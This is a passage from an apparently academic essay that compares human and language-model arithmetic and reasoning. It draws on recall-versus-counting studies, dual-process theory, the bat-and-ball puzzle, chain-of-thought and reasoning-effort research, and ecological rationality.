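Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that adults recall the answers to even the smallest sums. They analysed the times of 91 students who had solved every sum from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4 six times. With ties such as 2 + 2 left out, the times rose steadily with the size of both numbers. They proposed that adults still count, but so quickly and automatically that they don't notice. In a later version of the theory, the fast count works only for numbers up to 4, because people can hold only about four items in the focus of attention at once.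 The steps would have to be very fast, when ordinary silent counting takes around 125 milliseconds per step, according to Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*.

In *“Compacted” procedures for adults’ simple addition*, Chen and Campbell (2017) defend the view that adults recall the answers to simple sums. In data from a later experiment by researchers who think adults count quickly instead, people who nearly always reported recalling the answer were 48 milliseconds faster at adding 1 and 4 than at adding 2 and 3, although counting through both numbers takes five steps either way. Chen and Campbell also cite experiments on practice. If people use a procedure, practising it on some problems should make them faster on others, and this does happen with letter sums such as B + 5 = G, which people solve by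 counting. But practising sums like 4 + 3 doesn't speed up sums like 3 + 2.

In their reply, *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) focus on the response times. Chen and Campbell had used a recall model that predicts longer times for larger sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet object that the increase stops for small sums that include a number above 4, and that Chen and Campbell made it seem to continue by excluding sums to 9 and 10. Chen and Campbell excluded these on the grounds that people know the pairs that make 10 especially well. The reply doesn't address the practice experiments, which are probably the best evidence for recall.

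Newer methods haven't ended the dispute. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) asked 30 adults to point to the answers to sums on a line from 0 to 10. The finger first moved towards the larger number, even when it came second in the problem, and then turned towards the answer. When the larger number was 5, each extra unit in the smaller number delayed the turn by about 50 milliseconds, which looks like movement in steps.

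Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues scanned the brains of 128 people aged eight and over as they added. In eight- and nine-year-olds, many of whom still count, one region was more active for larger sums. Its response to size grew stronger with age, but only for sums of numbers up to 4, as expected if people count faster with age rather than switching to recall. But in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, Andras and Macizo (2026) found a problem-size effect among sixth graders across small sums, not only the very smallest. They think recall explains this better than counting does.

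Both sides may be partly right. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) simulates a learner who either counts or recalls the answer, whichever should be quicker, and whose counting also gets faster with practice. The model reproduced results from adults who spent three weeks learning letter sums, including that they memorized the larger problems first, presumably because those take longest to count. Neither counting nor recall completely replaced the other.

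If people turn out to do arithmetic by fast counting, that would weaken P1, because counting is an algorithm at any speed. If they recall the answers, that would support P1 only if recall is more than looking up an entry in a table, as it is in the model that Chen and Campbell use. In that model, a problem activates many stored facts at once, and it activates a fact more strongly if the two share a number or have answers of similar size. These facts inhibit one another until one dominates. The answer therefore depends on many partial matches, as it does in the bundles inside language models.

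### When recall resembles a heuristic bundle

The best evidence of this competition comes from people's mistakes in multiplication. *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* (Domahs, Domahs and colleagues, 2007) reviews research which found that most wrong answers are multiples of one of the numbers in the problem, such as 28 for 8 × 4, and that wrong answers close to the right one are more common than distant ones. A simple lookup table wouldn't produce this pattern, because a missing or damaged entry wouldn't make answers from neighbouring entries more likely.

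Verguts and Fias proposed a model in 2005 that treats the tens digit and the units digit separately. Given 7 × 4, the node for that problem becomes most active, and nodes for neighbouring problems, such as 7 × 3, 6 × 4 and 5 × 4, become slightly active. Each node supports a tens digit in one part of the model and a units digit in another. The answers to these three neighbours are 21, 24 and 20, so they all support the correct tens digit, 2. For 8 × 9 = 72, no neighbour has an answer in the seventies, so the correct tens digit gets no such support. This could explain why people find 8 × 9 harder than 7 × 4.

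If the model is right, wrong answers that share a digit with the correct one should be especially hard to reject. Domahs and colleagues tested this by asking students whether equations such as 8 × 4 = 36 were true. The right answer is 32. Both 28 and 36 are multiples of 4 and differ from it by 4, but only 36 has the correct tens digit. As predicted, the students found answers like 36 harder to reject than answers like 28. The study was small, with 24 participants left after the researchers excluded 20 for high error rates or eye movements that spoiled the brain recordings.

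Verguts and Fias's model of mental arithmetic partly resembles the heuristics in Llama3-8B. In both, many weak influences support parts of an answer, and their combined strength determines which answer is given. But ablations support the rules found in Llama3-8B, whereas Verguts and Fias built their model to fit people's behaviour, and nobody has observed its units in a brain. Their model also has a unit for each multiplication fact, so it is more like a table whose entries interfere with one another than a set of rules that would work on facts it had never stored.

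People do use rules of that more general kind when they judge answers. One is the odd-or-even check that rules out 6 × 4 = 23, which Krueger reported in 1986. In 1995 Lemaire and Fayol found that people relied on this check more when a problem was hard or when the proposed answer came soon after the problem. This is probably because recall and the check run at the same time. If memory supplies the product quickly enough, the person compares it with the proposed answer. Otherwise the odd-or-even check may finish first. People also use the "five rule" that any multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5.

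Both rules are heuristics, but it isn't clear that people combine them. Domahs and colleagues report that Masse and Lemaire tested answers that broke both rules at once, and that people rejected them no faster than answers that broke only one. So people seem to have used one rule or the other, not both together. The effects of other cues do add up, since a wrong answer is harder to reject if it is a multiple of one of the numbers in the problem, and harder again if it is also close to the right answer.

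People may not know that they use such rules. In Campbell and Fugelsang's (2001) *Strategy choice for arithmetic verification*, students judged whether additions were correct and reported using odd-or-even rules on only 2.2% of trials. Their most common report, on nearly 40% of trials, was that the equation simply looked right or wrong. A later section discusses whether these reports are evidence of how well people know their own methods.

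Parity can affect people even when they aren't trying to do arithmetic. Keha and colleagues showed 55 students multiplication equations in colored type and asked them to identify the color. The students were slower when a wrong answer had the right parity, as in 3 × 2 = 8, than when it didn't, as in 4 × 2 = 9, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Whether the equation was correct made no detectable difference, so the students may have registered that an answer was plausible without recalling the true one.

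### Choosing a method

Each problem also requires a choice of method. The developmental psychologist Robert Siegler and his colleagues explained how people might make this choice without deliberating. In the version he published with Jeff Shrager in 1984, a child solves a sum in roughly these steps.

1. Memory links each problem to several possible answers, some more strongly than others. To take invented numbers, 3 + 4 might have a link of 0.8 to the answer 7 and links of 0.1 to 6 and 8.
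2. The child retrieves one of these answers, with a probability that depends on its strength, so 7 comes to mind about 80% of the time.
3. If that answer's strength is above the child's confidence threshold, say 0.5, the child gives it. If not, the child may try again.
4. After a limited number of failed tries, the child counts instead, perhaps on fingers.
5. The answer that the child gives, right or wrong, becomes more strongly linked to the problem.

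Suppose a child's memory links 6 + 7 to 13 with strength 0.4 and to 12 and 14 with strength 0.3 each. No answer passes the threshold for recall, so the child counts. Each correct count strengthens the link to 13, until the child can recall 13 without counting. Mistakes strengthen the links to wrong answers in the same way. Larger sums take more steps to count, so they produce more mistakes and more competing answers, which is another explanation of the problem-size effect.

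In a later version by Siegler and Christopher Shipley, which Campbell and Fugelsang summarize, the learner compares whole strategies and chooses one by how fast it is and how likely it is to succeed. This fits how children change. *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* notes that they use several methods during the same period and that the efficient ones gradually take over. The choice itself may rest on a heuristic. Campbell and Fugelsang describe earlier work suggesting that people first sense how familiar a problem is and use this to decide whether to try recalling the answer or start calculating.

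Campbell and Fugelsang tested this by showing 48 students easy addition equations, half in digits and half in words, such as "three + four = eight". Recall should be less effective for the unfamiliar word form, and the students did calculate more often, on 41% of the word problems compared with about 25% of those in digits. They also took about half a second longer on the word problems, but their error rate rose only from 5.5% to 7.4%.

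In the tests by de Varda and colleagues, language models had much more trouble with the same change. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since the students only had to judge one-digit sums, while the models had to produce answers to a wider range of problems. Still, they suggest that people benefit from having several methods. When an unfamiliar format made recall less reliable, the students had a slower method that still worked. The models that failed on words seem to have had no equivalent when answering directly.

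### Arithmetic on the street

But people can be just as sensitive to the setting of a problem. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied five children aged nine to 15 who worked at street stalls and markets in Recife, Brazil. The researchers first posed as customers and asked about prices and change. Some days later they gave the same children a formal pencil-and-paper test with the same numbers and operations. The children answered about 98% of the questions correctly at work, 74% on the formal test's word problems, and 37% on its bare calculations.

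One 12-year-old was selling coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. Asked for the price of four, the child started from 105, the price of three, and added 30 and then 5 to reach 140. On paper, the same child worked out 35 × 4 as 200. The child correctly multiplied 4 × 5 to get 20, but then added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of after.

Five children are a very small sample, and the settings also differed, since the stall was familiar and the child had probably sold three coconuts many times. But the results make it hard to argue that people reason about arithmetic because they follow the algorithm from school. These children did far better with their own methods, and someone who had seen only the written test would have badly underestimated them.

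This also weakens the argument that a model's failure on "forty-four plus twenty-two" proves its success on 44 + 22 involved no reasoning. By the same argument, the child's failure on paper would prove that selling coconuts involved no reasoning. At the stall, the child added 35 to the price of three coconuts in two parts. This is decomposition, and it guarantees the right answer if the starting price and the additions are right, so the failure on paper doesn't show that the child used a heuristic bundle at the stall.

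### 36 + 59 in a person and in a model

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. People can choose from several methods.

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Column method | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| Splitting tens and units | 30 + 50 = 80; 6 + 9 = 15; 80 + 15 = 95 |
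| Rounding and correcting | 36 + 60 = 96; 96 − 1 = 95 |
| Going through a round number | 59 + 1 = 60; 60 + 35 = 95 |

People and Claude are most alike in how they handle 6 + 9. A person who uses the column method or splits the tens and units will probably recall that 6 + 9 is 15, and if the competition models are right, this answer emerges from many stored sums that are active at once. Claude has a feature for 6 + 9, so both rely on a small learned fact that they can reuse in many larger problems. But the person recalls 15, which includes the 1 to carry, while Claude's feature supplies only the last digit and the tens come from the estimate.

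That difference affects the rest of the sum. All four human methods find the tens through exact steps and need no estimate. People can use an estimate to reject "36 + 59 = 45", because the answer has to be above 80. They can also reject 94, because an even number plus an odd number is odd. Together, these checks come close to what Claude does. But the evidence that people use such cues comes mainly from tasks in which they judge an answer they are given. The human studies described here don't show adults producing the answer to a two-digit sum by estimating its size and then picking the nearest number with the right last digit.

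It is harder than it seems to tell from an error how an answer was produced, because the same wrong answer can come from skipping a step in a sequence or from a weak signal about the tens. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. GPT-J's wrong answers were also most often exactly 10 too low, but apparently not because it failed to carry.

People and models both do arithmetic partly in sequence and partly in parallel. Stored facts may compete in parallel while a person recalls 6 + 9, and a network works in stages, layer by layer. They differ in what determines the number of steps. Llama3-8B uses the same 32 layers for a direct answer, whether the sum is 3 + 4 or 36 + 59. A person can take one step for the first and three for the second, and keep going for a longer sum as long as they don't lose track. Keeping track uses working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information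 in mind. When Cragg and colleagues gave children and adults a second task that occupied working memory, it interfered with their arithmetic whichever method they used, including recall.

People also choose between whole methods. With 36 + 59, an adult may notice that 59 is almost 60 and round it, while with 34 + 52 the same adult may just add the tens and the units. Llama3-8B also treats sums differently, with different neurons active for each, but all the rules that respond to a problem contribute to the same set of scores at the same time. The researchers found no mechanism that compares complete methods and uses the better one, though they weren't specifically looking for one. This applies only to direct answers, because a model that writes a chain of thought can set out any method.

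The column method separates people from models less than one might expect. Claude can describe carrying the 1 but didn't add 36 and 59 that way, and many people who learned to carry at school would round 59 to 60 if they had to do the sum in their heads. They can still use the column method when they need to, for instance on paper, but that ability doesn't explain how they got 95 this time.

P1 therefore holds for only some parts of human arithmetic. It is fairly well supported for the recall of multiplication facts, where partial matches seem to compete, and there is good evidence that people use individual heuristics to reject wrong answers. It is probably false in most cases for a whole sum like 36 + 59, because people combine recalled facts in an order that gives the right answer whenever each fact is right. A defender of the denial argument can fairly say that people use a bundle of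 heuristics only for parts of a calculation, while a model uses one to produce the whole answer.

This is a problem for the parity argument, because P1 and P2 have to be true of the same piece of thinking. P1 is most secure for the recall of a fact like 7 × 4 = 28, but P2 is least convincing there, since many people would say that remembering a product isn't reasoning. Working out 36 + 59 by rounding is a much better example of reasoning, but it isn't a heuristic bundle. The most promising counterexample to D2 in arithmetic is the person who rejects 23 because the product must be even. That judgement looks like an inference, because it uses a general fact about numbers to rule out an answer, but it can happen quickly and without the person noticing. Whether it counts as reasoning depends on whether reasoning can be fast and automatic.

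## Dual-process theory: is fast, intuitive thinking reasoning?

Many psychologists divide human thinking into two kinds, one quick and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the labels System 1 and System 2, but psychologists had been working on such "dual-process" theories since the 1970s. The theories bear on P2, the premise that people are reasoning when a heuristic bundle supplies their answer. If only the slow kind is reasoning, the parity argument loses its best example from arithmetic, the quick rejection of 6 × 4 = 23.

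### What separates Type 1 from Type 2

Theorists have attached a long list of properties to each kind of thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, cut the lists down to a few defining features. They also replaced "System" with "Type", because "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, but many unrelated processes are quick and intuitive.

Type 1 processing is autonomous. It starts when something triggers it and puts little load on working memory. Type 2 processing depends on working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs to work out what would follow if it were true.

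| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; keeps suppositions apart from beliefs |
| Typical features | Fast, parallel, unconscious, associative, often biased | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, often correct |

The typical features have many exceptions. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to infer Type 1 processing from speed alone, or to blame it for every mistake. People can use working memory quickly and carelessly, and they can think hard and still be wrong. Type 1 processing also includes applying rules that someone has practised until they are automatic. A child may have to think about why an even number times any whole number is even, but years later may effortlessly reject 23 as such a product.

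Arithmetic doesn't divide neatly into Type 1 and Type 2 processing, however. Cragg and colleagues found that occupying people's working memory interfered even with recalling the answers to sums, which ought to be a clear case of Type 1 processing. If Type 1 means using "little" working memory rather than none, the definition has to specify how little.

### The bat and the ball

The standard illustration is a puzzle. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

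The ball costs 5 cents. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

The wrong answer, 10 cents, comes from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, which would be right if the bat cost $1.00. To find the mistake, a person can suppose the ball costs 10 cents, work out the bat's price from that, and compare the total with $1.10. This requires decoupling, because the 10 cents is now only a supposition, and working memory, to hold one price while calculating the other.

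Evans and Stanovich explain such cases with a "default-interventionist" theory. Type 1 processing produces a default answer, which Type 2 processing may then check and replace. People are less likely to reconsider an answer that feels right, even on tasks where that feeling is unrelated to accuracy. In their view, working memory is so limited that most behaviour has to follow the defaults.

The better evidence for this theory comes from a different task, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. In experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants accepted an invalid argument 71% of the time when it concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but only 10% of the time when an argument of the same form concluded that some millionaires are not rich. Their belief in the conclusion influenced their answers, although the task was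 to judge the logic. In later experiments, participants relied more on belief and less on logic when they faced a deadline or had to remember something at the same time. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, one would expect more random errors, which would have weakened the influence of belief as well.

### When the first answer is already correct

If the default-interventionist account is right, most people who say 5 cents should have thought of 10 cents first and then corrected it. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, tested this in seven studies using a "two-response" method. Participants first answered the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure while a second task occupied their working memory. They then had time to reconsider their answer. The deadline and the second task leave little room for Type 2 processing, so the first answer should be close to pure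 intuition.

Many of the people who ended with the right answer had started with it. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow*, which reviews this and similar studies, calls it their key finding but notes that correct final answers are infrequent. The studies therefore show that when people get the bat-and-ball problem right, deliberate correction is often not the reason, but they don't show that intuition is usually right about it. The same review describes evidence that people who give the wrong intuitive answer are often sensitive to its conflict with the logic of the problem.

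Wim De Neys's "hybrid" account concludes that people can have correct and incorrect intuitions about the same problem at the same time, and that the stronger one determines their first answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person's intuition for 10 cents has a strength of 0.8 and their intuition for 5 cents a strength of 0.2. This person says 10 cents and feels little doubt. A second person, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, also says 10 cents at first, but the near tie produces doubt, which makes this person more likely to stop and think. A third person, with strengths of 0.2 and 0.8, says 5 cents immediately. Deliberation still matters on this account, but it isn't the only source of correct answers.

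The correct intuition presumably comes from practice. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave participants 50 standard and control versions of the bat-and-ball problem, again asking for a first hunch and then a considered answer. According to a conference poster by Raoelison (2019), repetition had little effect overall. Few people learned to solve the problem without instruction or feedback, but those who did kept solving it, and their intuitive answers became correct.

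Training can also be quite specific, leaving a person with good intuitions for one kind of problem and bad ones for another. The forum post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* fits this idea, though it is only one person's report. The writer dislikes effortful thought but scores two out of three on the short test that contains the puzzle. Another question on the test is about lily pads that double in area every day. The writer finds it obvious that they cover the second half of the lake faster than the first, but still feels the pull of 10 cents on the bat and ball question.

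The deadline and memory task in the two-response method reduce Type 2 processing but may not eliminate it, and getting 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem takes very little calculation once someone sees how. Researchers still disagree about how many of the correct first answers are intuitive.

### Are there really two types?

Some critics doubt that thinking divides into two types at all. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or properties (fast or slow, conscious or unconscious, and so on) can combine in 64 ways, and that a strict two-system theory allows only two of those combinations. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theory needs all the properties to occur together, because only one or two of them define the two types of thinking.

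Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that intuition and deliberation both work by applying rules. Evans and Stanovich accept this but don't think it matters, because rules can describe any process that a computer could model, so two different mechanisms could both follow rules. The same reply applies to language models, because finding rules inside a network doesn't show which type of processing they belong to, if either.

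Another objection to dual-process theory is that thinking varies continuously from casual to careful. Evans and Stanovich agree that it does, but say this variation occurs within Type 2 processing, where people can put in more or less effort. They add that brain imaging shows different regions are active when people answer from belief than when they answer from logic, and that intelligence predicts success mainly on problems where the intuitive answer is wrong.

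*Only One?* (2013), a short commentary published alongside Evans and Stanovich's article, objects that their model ends up looking much like the single-process theory they reject. The objection has some force, because a single process that falls back on less demanding rules when time or memory runs short could also explain why deadlines make people rely more on belief. Evans and Stanovich find this explanation implausible given the rest of the evidence, but it isn't absurd. If thinking turns out to be a continuum, there is no natural boundary at which reasoning begins, and anyone who wants to exclude intuition will have to choose one.

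### What follows for P2

Type 1 and Type 2 processes differ in how they use working memory. Either type can be a heuristic or an algorithm, depending on whether it guarantees the right answer.

| | Heuristic | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Instantly rejecting 23 because it is odd | Instantly subtracting and halving to get 5 cents, after long practice |
| Type 2 | Deliberately rounding prices to estimate a bill | Doing column subtraction in one's head |

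Evans and Stanovich sometimes write as if only Type 2 processing were reasoning, describing Type 2 processes as the "higher order reasoning processes" that intervene on Type 1 defaults. If that is right, people often don't reason. A practised solver who instantly answers 5 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle isn't reasoning, while someone who thinks hard about it and still concludes 10 cents is. On this view, one can consistently deny that a model reasons when it answers directly, provided that direct answers are equivalent to Type 1 processing.

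But this position doesn't support D2, the premise that answering from a heuristic bundle is never reasoning. Someone choosing between two flats might deliberately weigh several rules of thumb, such as avoiding ground floors and not paying more than a third of one's income in rent. This person uses working memory to combine heuristics into one answer. The strict view counts that as reasoning, so people who accept it must reject D2. They need a different premise, that an answer isn't reasoning if it comes from autonomous processing. Whether a model's direct answer is reasoning would then depend on whether it involves anything like working memory or supposition, and the evidence that models subtract with a heuristic bundle would be irrelevant.

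The alternative is to count trained intuition as reasoning. The two-response experiments make this more attractive. If two people both get 5 cents from the same relation between the prices, it seems odd to say that only the slower one reasoned. But this view doesn't by itself make D2 false, since the fast solver may be using a practised algorithm instead of a heuristic bundle, so the parity argument still needs a case like the odd-or-even check. If that check counts as reasoning, anyone who wants to exclude models must find some other difference, such as how the intuition was acquired or whether its owner can verify it.

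Evans and Stanovich also insist that rationality belongs to whole people, not to processes within them. A person's ability to recognise faces, for example, can be efficient or inefficient but not rational or irrational. They don't extend this point to reasoning, and they call some processes reasoning processes. If the same were true of reasoning, we could ask whether a person or a model reasons, but it would be a mistake to ask whether a bundle of heuristics inside a brain or a network does.

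### Do direct answers and chains of thought fit the two types?

AI researchers often compare a direct answer to Type 1 processing and a chain of thought to Type 2, but they disagree about which type language models use by default. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, write that language models can be considered "System 1 machines by design", because they rely on statistical associations learned from text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines", because they write one token at a time and can work through a problem in steps. These labels are based on association and serial output, which are only typical features of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, respectively.

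Abramski and colleagues also compared networks of related words. They built one from free associations (as when "doctor" makes someone think of "sick") to stand for System 1, and two from definitions and categories to stand for System 2. The networks had clearly distinct structures for people but not for two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B. But the "System 2" networks for people came from WordNet, a large lexical database, rather than from people deliberating, so we can learn something from the result about how the models organise words but rather little about how they think.

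Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, give a better reason for the comparison. A model runs its input through its layers once to produce each token, a process they consider automatic rather than deliberate. When the model writes out steps, though, those steps become part of the input for the next token, so its text works like the notepad people use for sums they can't do in their heads.

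This makes a direct answer look like Type 1 processing, but producing one can still involve more than one step. In the month questions that Feucht and colleagues studied, Llama-3.1-8B reached 14 as an intermediate result before it reached February, without writing anything. This isn't much like human working memory, since the number of layers is fixed, but it is more than an association between a question and an answer.

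### Intuitive errors in older models

Hagendorff and colleagues gave 150 new puzzles, 50 of them modelled on the bat and the ball, to people and to ten OpenAI models released between 2018 and 2023. The earliest models mostly gave nonsensical answers. As the models improved, they began to make the mistakes the puzzles were designed to elicit. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 5% of the time, compared with 55% and 38% for people. But the later version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 got 59% right, and the one based on GPT-4 got 96%.

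Both versions of ChatGPT usually wrote out their working. To test whether this explained their accuracy, the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong rose from 0% to 10%. GPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra raised its accuracy from 5% to 28%, though it also gave many more wrong answers other than the tempting ones.

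Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 gave the intuitive wrong answer more often, much as people rely more on intuition when they face a deadline or a memory task. But most of GPT-4's correct answers didn't depend on the chain of thought, just as many people who solve the bat-and-ball problem have the right answer before they deliberate. So we can't assume that a model or a person needed explicit steps to reach a correct answer.

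Hagendorff and colleagues also tried to train GPT-3-davinci-003's "intuition" by showing it examples of solved puzzles before each new one. On puzzles like the bat and the ball, its accuracy rose from 0% to 78% after 30 examples. People rarely learned from 50 such problems, but they weren't shown the solutions. On another type of puzzle, about machines making objects, the model's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples, but it could get those right by repeating a length of time from the question. Some of the older, weaker models had solved a few of them by accident this way. Whether trained intuition counts as reasoning depends partly on whether the model learned how the quantities are related or only a trick for one format.

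Yax and colleagues found the same progression from nonsense through human-like mistakes to better-than-human scores in a 2024 study, which they summarize in *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* on Springer Nature Communities. They tested about a dozen models, and only a few came close to the human mix of right and tempting wrong answers. The rest did much better or much worse. Some models made mistakes similar to people's on a few famous puzzles, but the questions people found hardest weren't always the hardest for the models.

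These studies are out of date as descriptions of AI. Certain models made intuitive errors on such puzzles at a certain stage of development, so the argument about reasoning can't rest on those errors.

### Heuristics inside a chain of thought

If a chain of thought were Type 2 processing throughout, one might expect each step to serve the goal. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *First Heuristic Then Rational* with word problems that contained irrelevant facts. In one example, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The question is how many apples Judy has, and the correct chain is 5, 7, 9. The problem also gives the number of apples Judy's mother has, an irrelevant fact that mentions Judy, as the question does.

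The models often used irrelevant facts that shared a name with the question. On a set of school-level problems, PaLM 2 did this 58% of the time, compared with 18% when the irrelevant fact didn't share a name. For GPT-4, the figures were 36% and 21%. On simpler artificial problems, GPT-4 was almost never misled.

The researchers then took five-step problems, supplied the correct chain up to a certain point, and checked whether the model chose the right next fact or a misleading one. The models chose the misleading fact more often when more steps remained, most clearly in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the models could plan only a few steps ahead and relied on heuristics when the goal was further away. They studied four models that are now old and looked only at what the models wrote, so current reasoning models may behave differently. But the result shows that a model can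 write a step-by-step solution and still choose some of its steps by a crude cue, much as people can deliberate at length about the wrong facts.

### Tokens and thinking time

Newer research compares how much text reasoning models write with how long people think. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave models and people seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles about coloured grids. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the models wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and the coloured grids were the most. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that for the model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token count and human thinking time averaged 0.57 within each type of problem and was 0.97 across the seven types, where 1 is a perfect match.

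The within-type figure is more informative, because almost any measure of difficulty would rank one-line sums below grid puzzles. Even so, long questions take people longer to read and may lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled statistically for question length in a study of abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some facts. Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times, but after the control, the number of tokens that the model GPT-OSS-120B wrote was still clearly related to how long people took.

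Hu and Wang looked for a similar match in finer details. People took longer over sums that involve carrying, but reliably so only when the sums were written in digits rather than words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more for sums with carrying when they were in digits. This is difficult to explain if the model just writes a lot about everything. Vankov and colleagues had suggested something like this in an earlier critique, partly because reasoning models can write at length even about 2 + 2.

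These findings still don't show that the tokens do what working memory does. The same problems can require more work from two systems for different reasons, and a long division takes more steps than a short one for anybody who does it in steps. In Hu and Wang's study, the models wrote the most on a task labelled "intuitive reasoning", which involved judging causes in short stories. If the label is apt, the amount of text is a poor guide to whether a task calls for intuition or deliberation.

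Hu and Wang also describe a result that separates the length of a text from the way a model distributes its effort. Developers usually make a small reasoning model by training it to imitate the chains of thought of a larger one. The imitators still wrote long chains of thought, but the average match with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. They had learned to write text that looks like deliberation, but had not learned as well when to deliberate more.

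### Turning the effort up and down

Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which lets researchers change the amount of "deliberation" directly. Hu and Wang compared low, medium and high effort in two GPT-OSS models and found that the match with human response times was almost the same at all three levels. But this was a weak test, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, especially for arithmetic. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. Hu and Wang suggest that the setting works as an upper limit and that training largely determines how much a model writes for each problem.

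Stronger changes do affect behaviour, though not always in the direction one would expect from Type 2 processing. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six recent models shop in a simulated online grocery store, with reasoning either off or set to high. Some models saw a preselected product, which is supposed to work on people automatically, while others saw what other shoppers chose, which is supposed to work through reflection. With more reasoning, the models were on average less influenced by the preselected product and more influenced by other shoppers' choices.

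This fits dual-process theory quite well, since more deliberation should weaken an automatic influence and give a reflective one more chance to work. But these effects are averages, and the first came mainly from the companies' larger models and the second from their smaller ones. Halimeh and colleagues apply the comparison only to observable behaviour and don't conclude that the models have two types of processing.

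*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* also found that more reasoning can make the strongest models harder to influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when a product was preselected, possibly because it used extra tokens to evaluate the preselection. If so, it behaved a little like a person who slows down when two answers conflict, even though nobody had changed its effort setting.

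*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort settings often add thinking tokens for only a small gain in accuracy. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that a reasoning model could skip its thinking text and still match its usual results on two sets of formal proofs, if it made several attempts and a program checked them. On one set it solved 36% of the problems this way, compared with 35% in a single attempt with full thinking, and used about a quarter of the tokens. The model still had to write the proofs, so these weren't direct answers, but the result is another reason not to treat the labelled "thinking" as the only place where a model can work through a problem.

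### A notepad is not working memory

Writing things down helps a language model because it can put an intermediate result into its text and use it later. People use working memory partly for the same purpose, and holding on to intermediate results makes longer calculations possible for both.

The text a model generates is more like paper than human working memory, as Hagendorff and colleagues' comparison with a notepad implies. Working memory holds only a few items, which fade or interfere with one another, and differences in people's capacity predict how well they reason. A model's text remains unchanged, can run to many thousands of words, and is all available at each step. A person with a notepad still needs working memory to decide what to write and to understand it.

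Type 2 processing also has to inhibit the tempting answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who first thinks of 10 cents has to hold that answer back to give the correct one, 5 cents. A chain of thought that goes straight to the equation may never have involved a competing answer, so its length isn't evidence of inhibition. To find inhibition in a model, researchers would have to show that the network prepared the wrong answer and then suppressed it.

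Decoupling is a more promising point of comparison. A model can write "suppose the ball costs 10 cents", work out that the total would be $1.20, and reject the supposition. If those lines determine what comes next, the model is using a supposition in much the way that Evans and Stanovich describe, although it keeps the supposition on the page and not in working memory. Finding out whether the lines do determine the answer takes more than counting tokens, and requires experiments that change the text or the network.

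## Ecological rationality: when a heuristic is good reasoning

The parity argument can rely on heuristics that people use deliberately instead of on fast intuitions. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that such heuristics are often more accurate than methods that use all the available information. On their view, called ecological rationality, a heuristic is rational when it fits the structure of the environment where someone uses it. If they are right, people can reason well by using heuristics, which is the strongest support for P2.

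### From Simon to the adaptive toolbox

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer. In the 1950s he proposed that people "satisfice", which means they settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A house hunter who satisfices decides what would be acceptable, views houses one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, stress that Simon attributed this to the difficulty of the problems as well as the limits of the human mind. Chess, for instance, has an optimal sequence of moves, but neither a grandmaster nor a computer can find it. Simon's approach, known as bounded rationality, judges people by what they can achieve within these limits.

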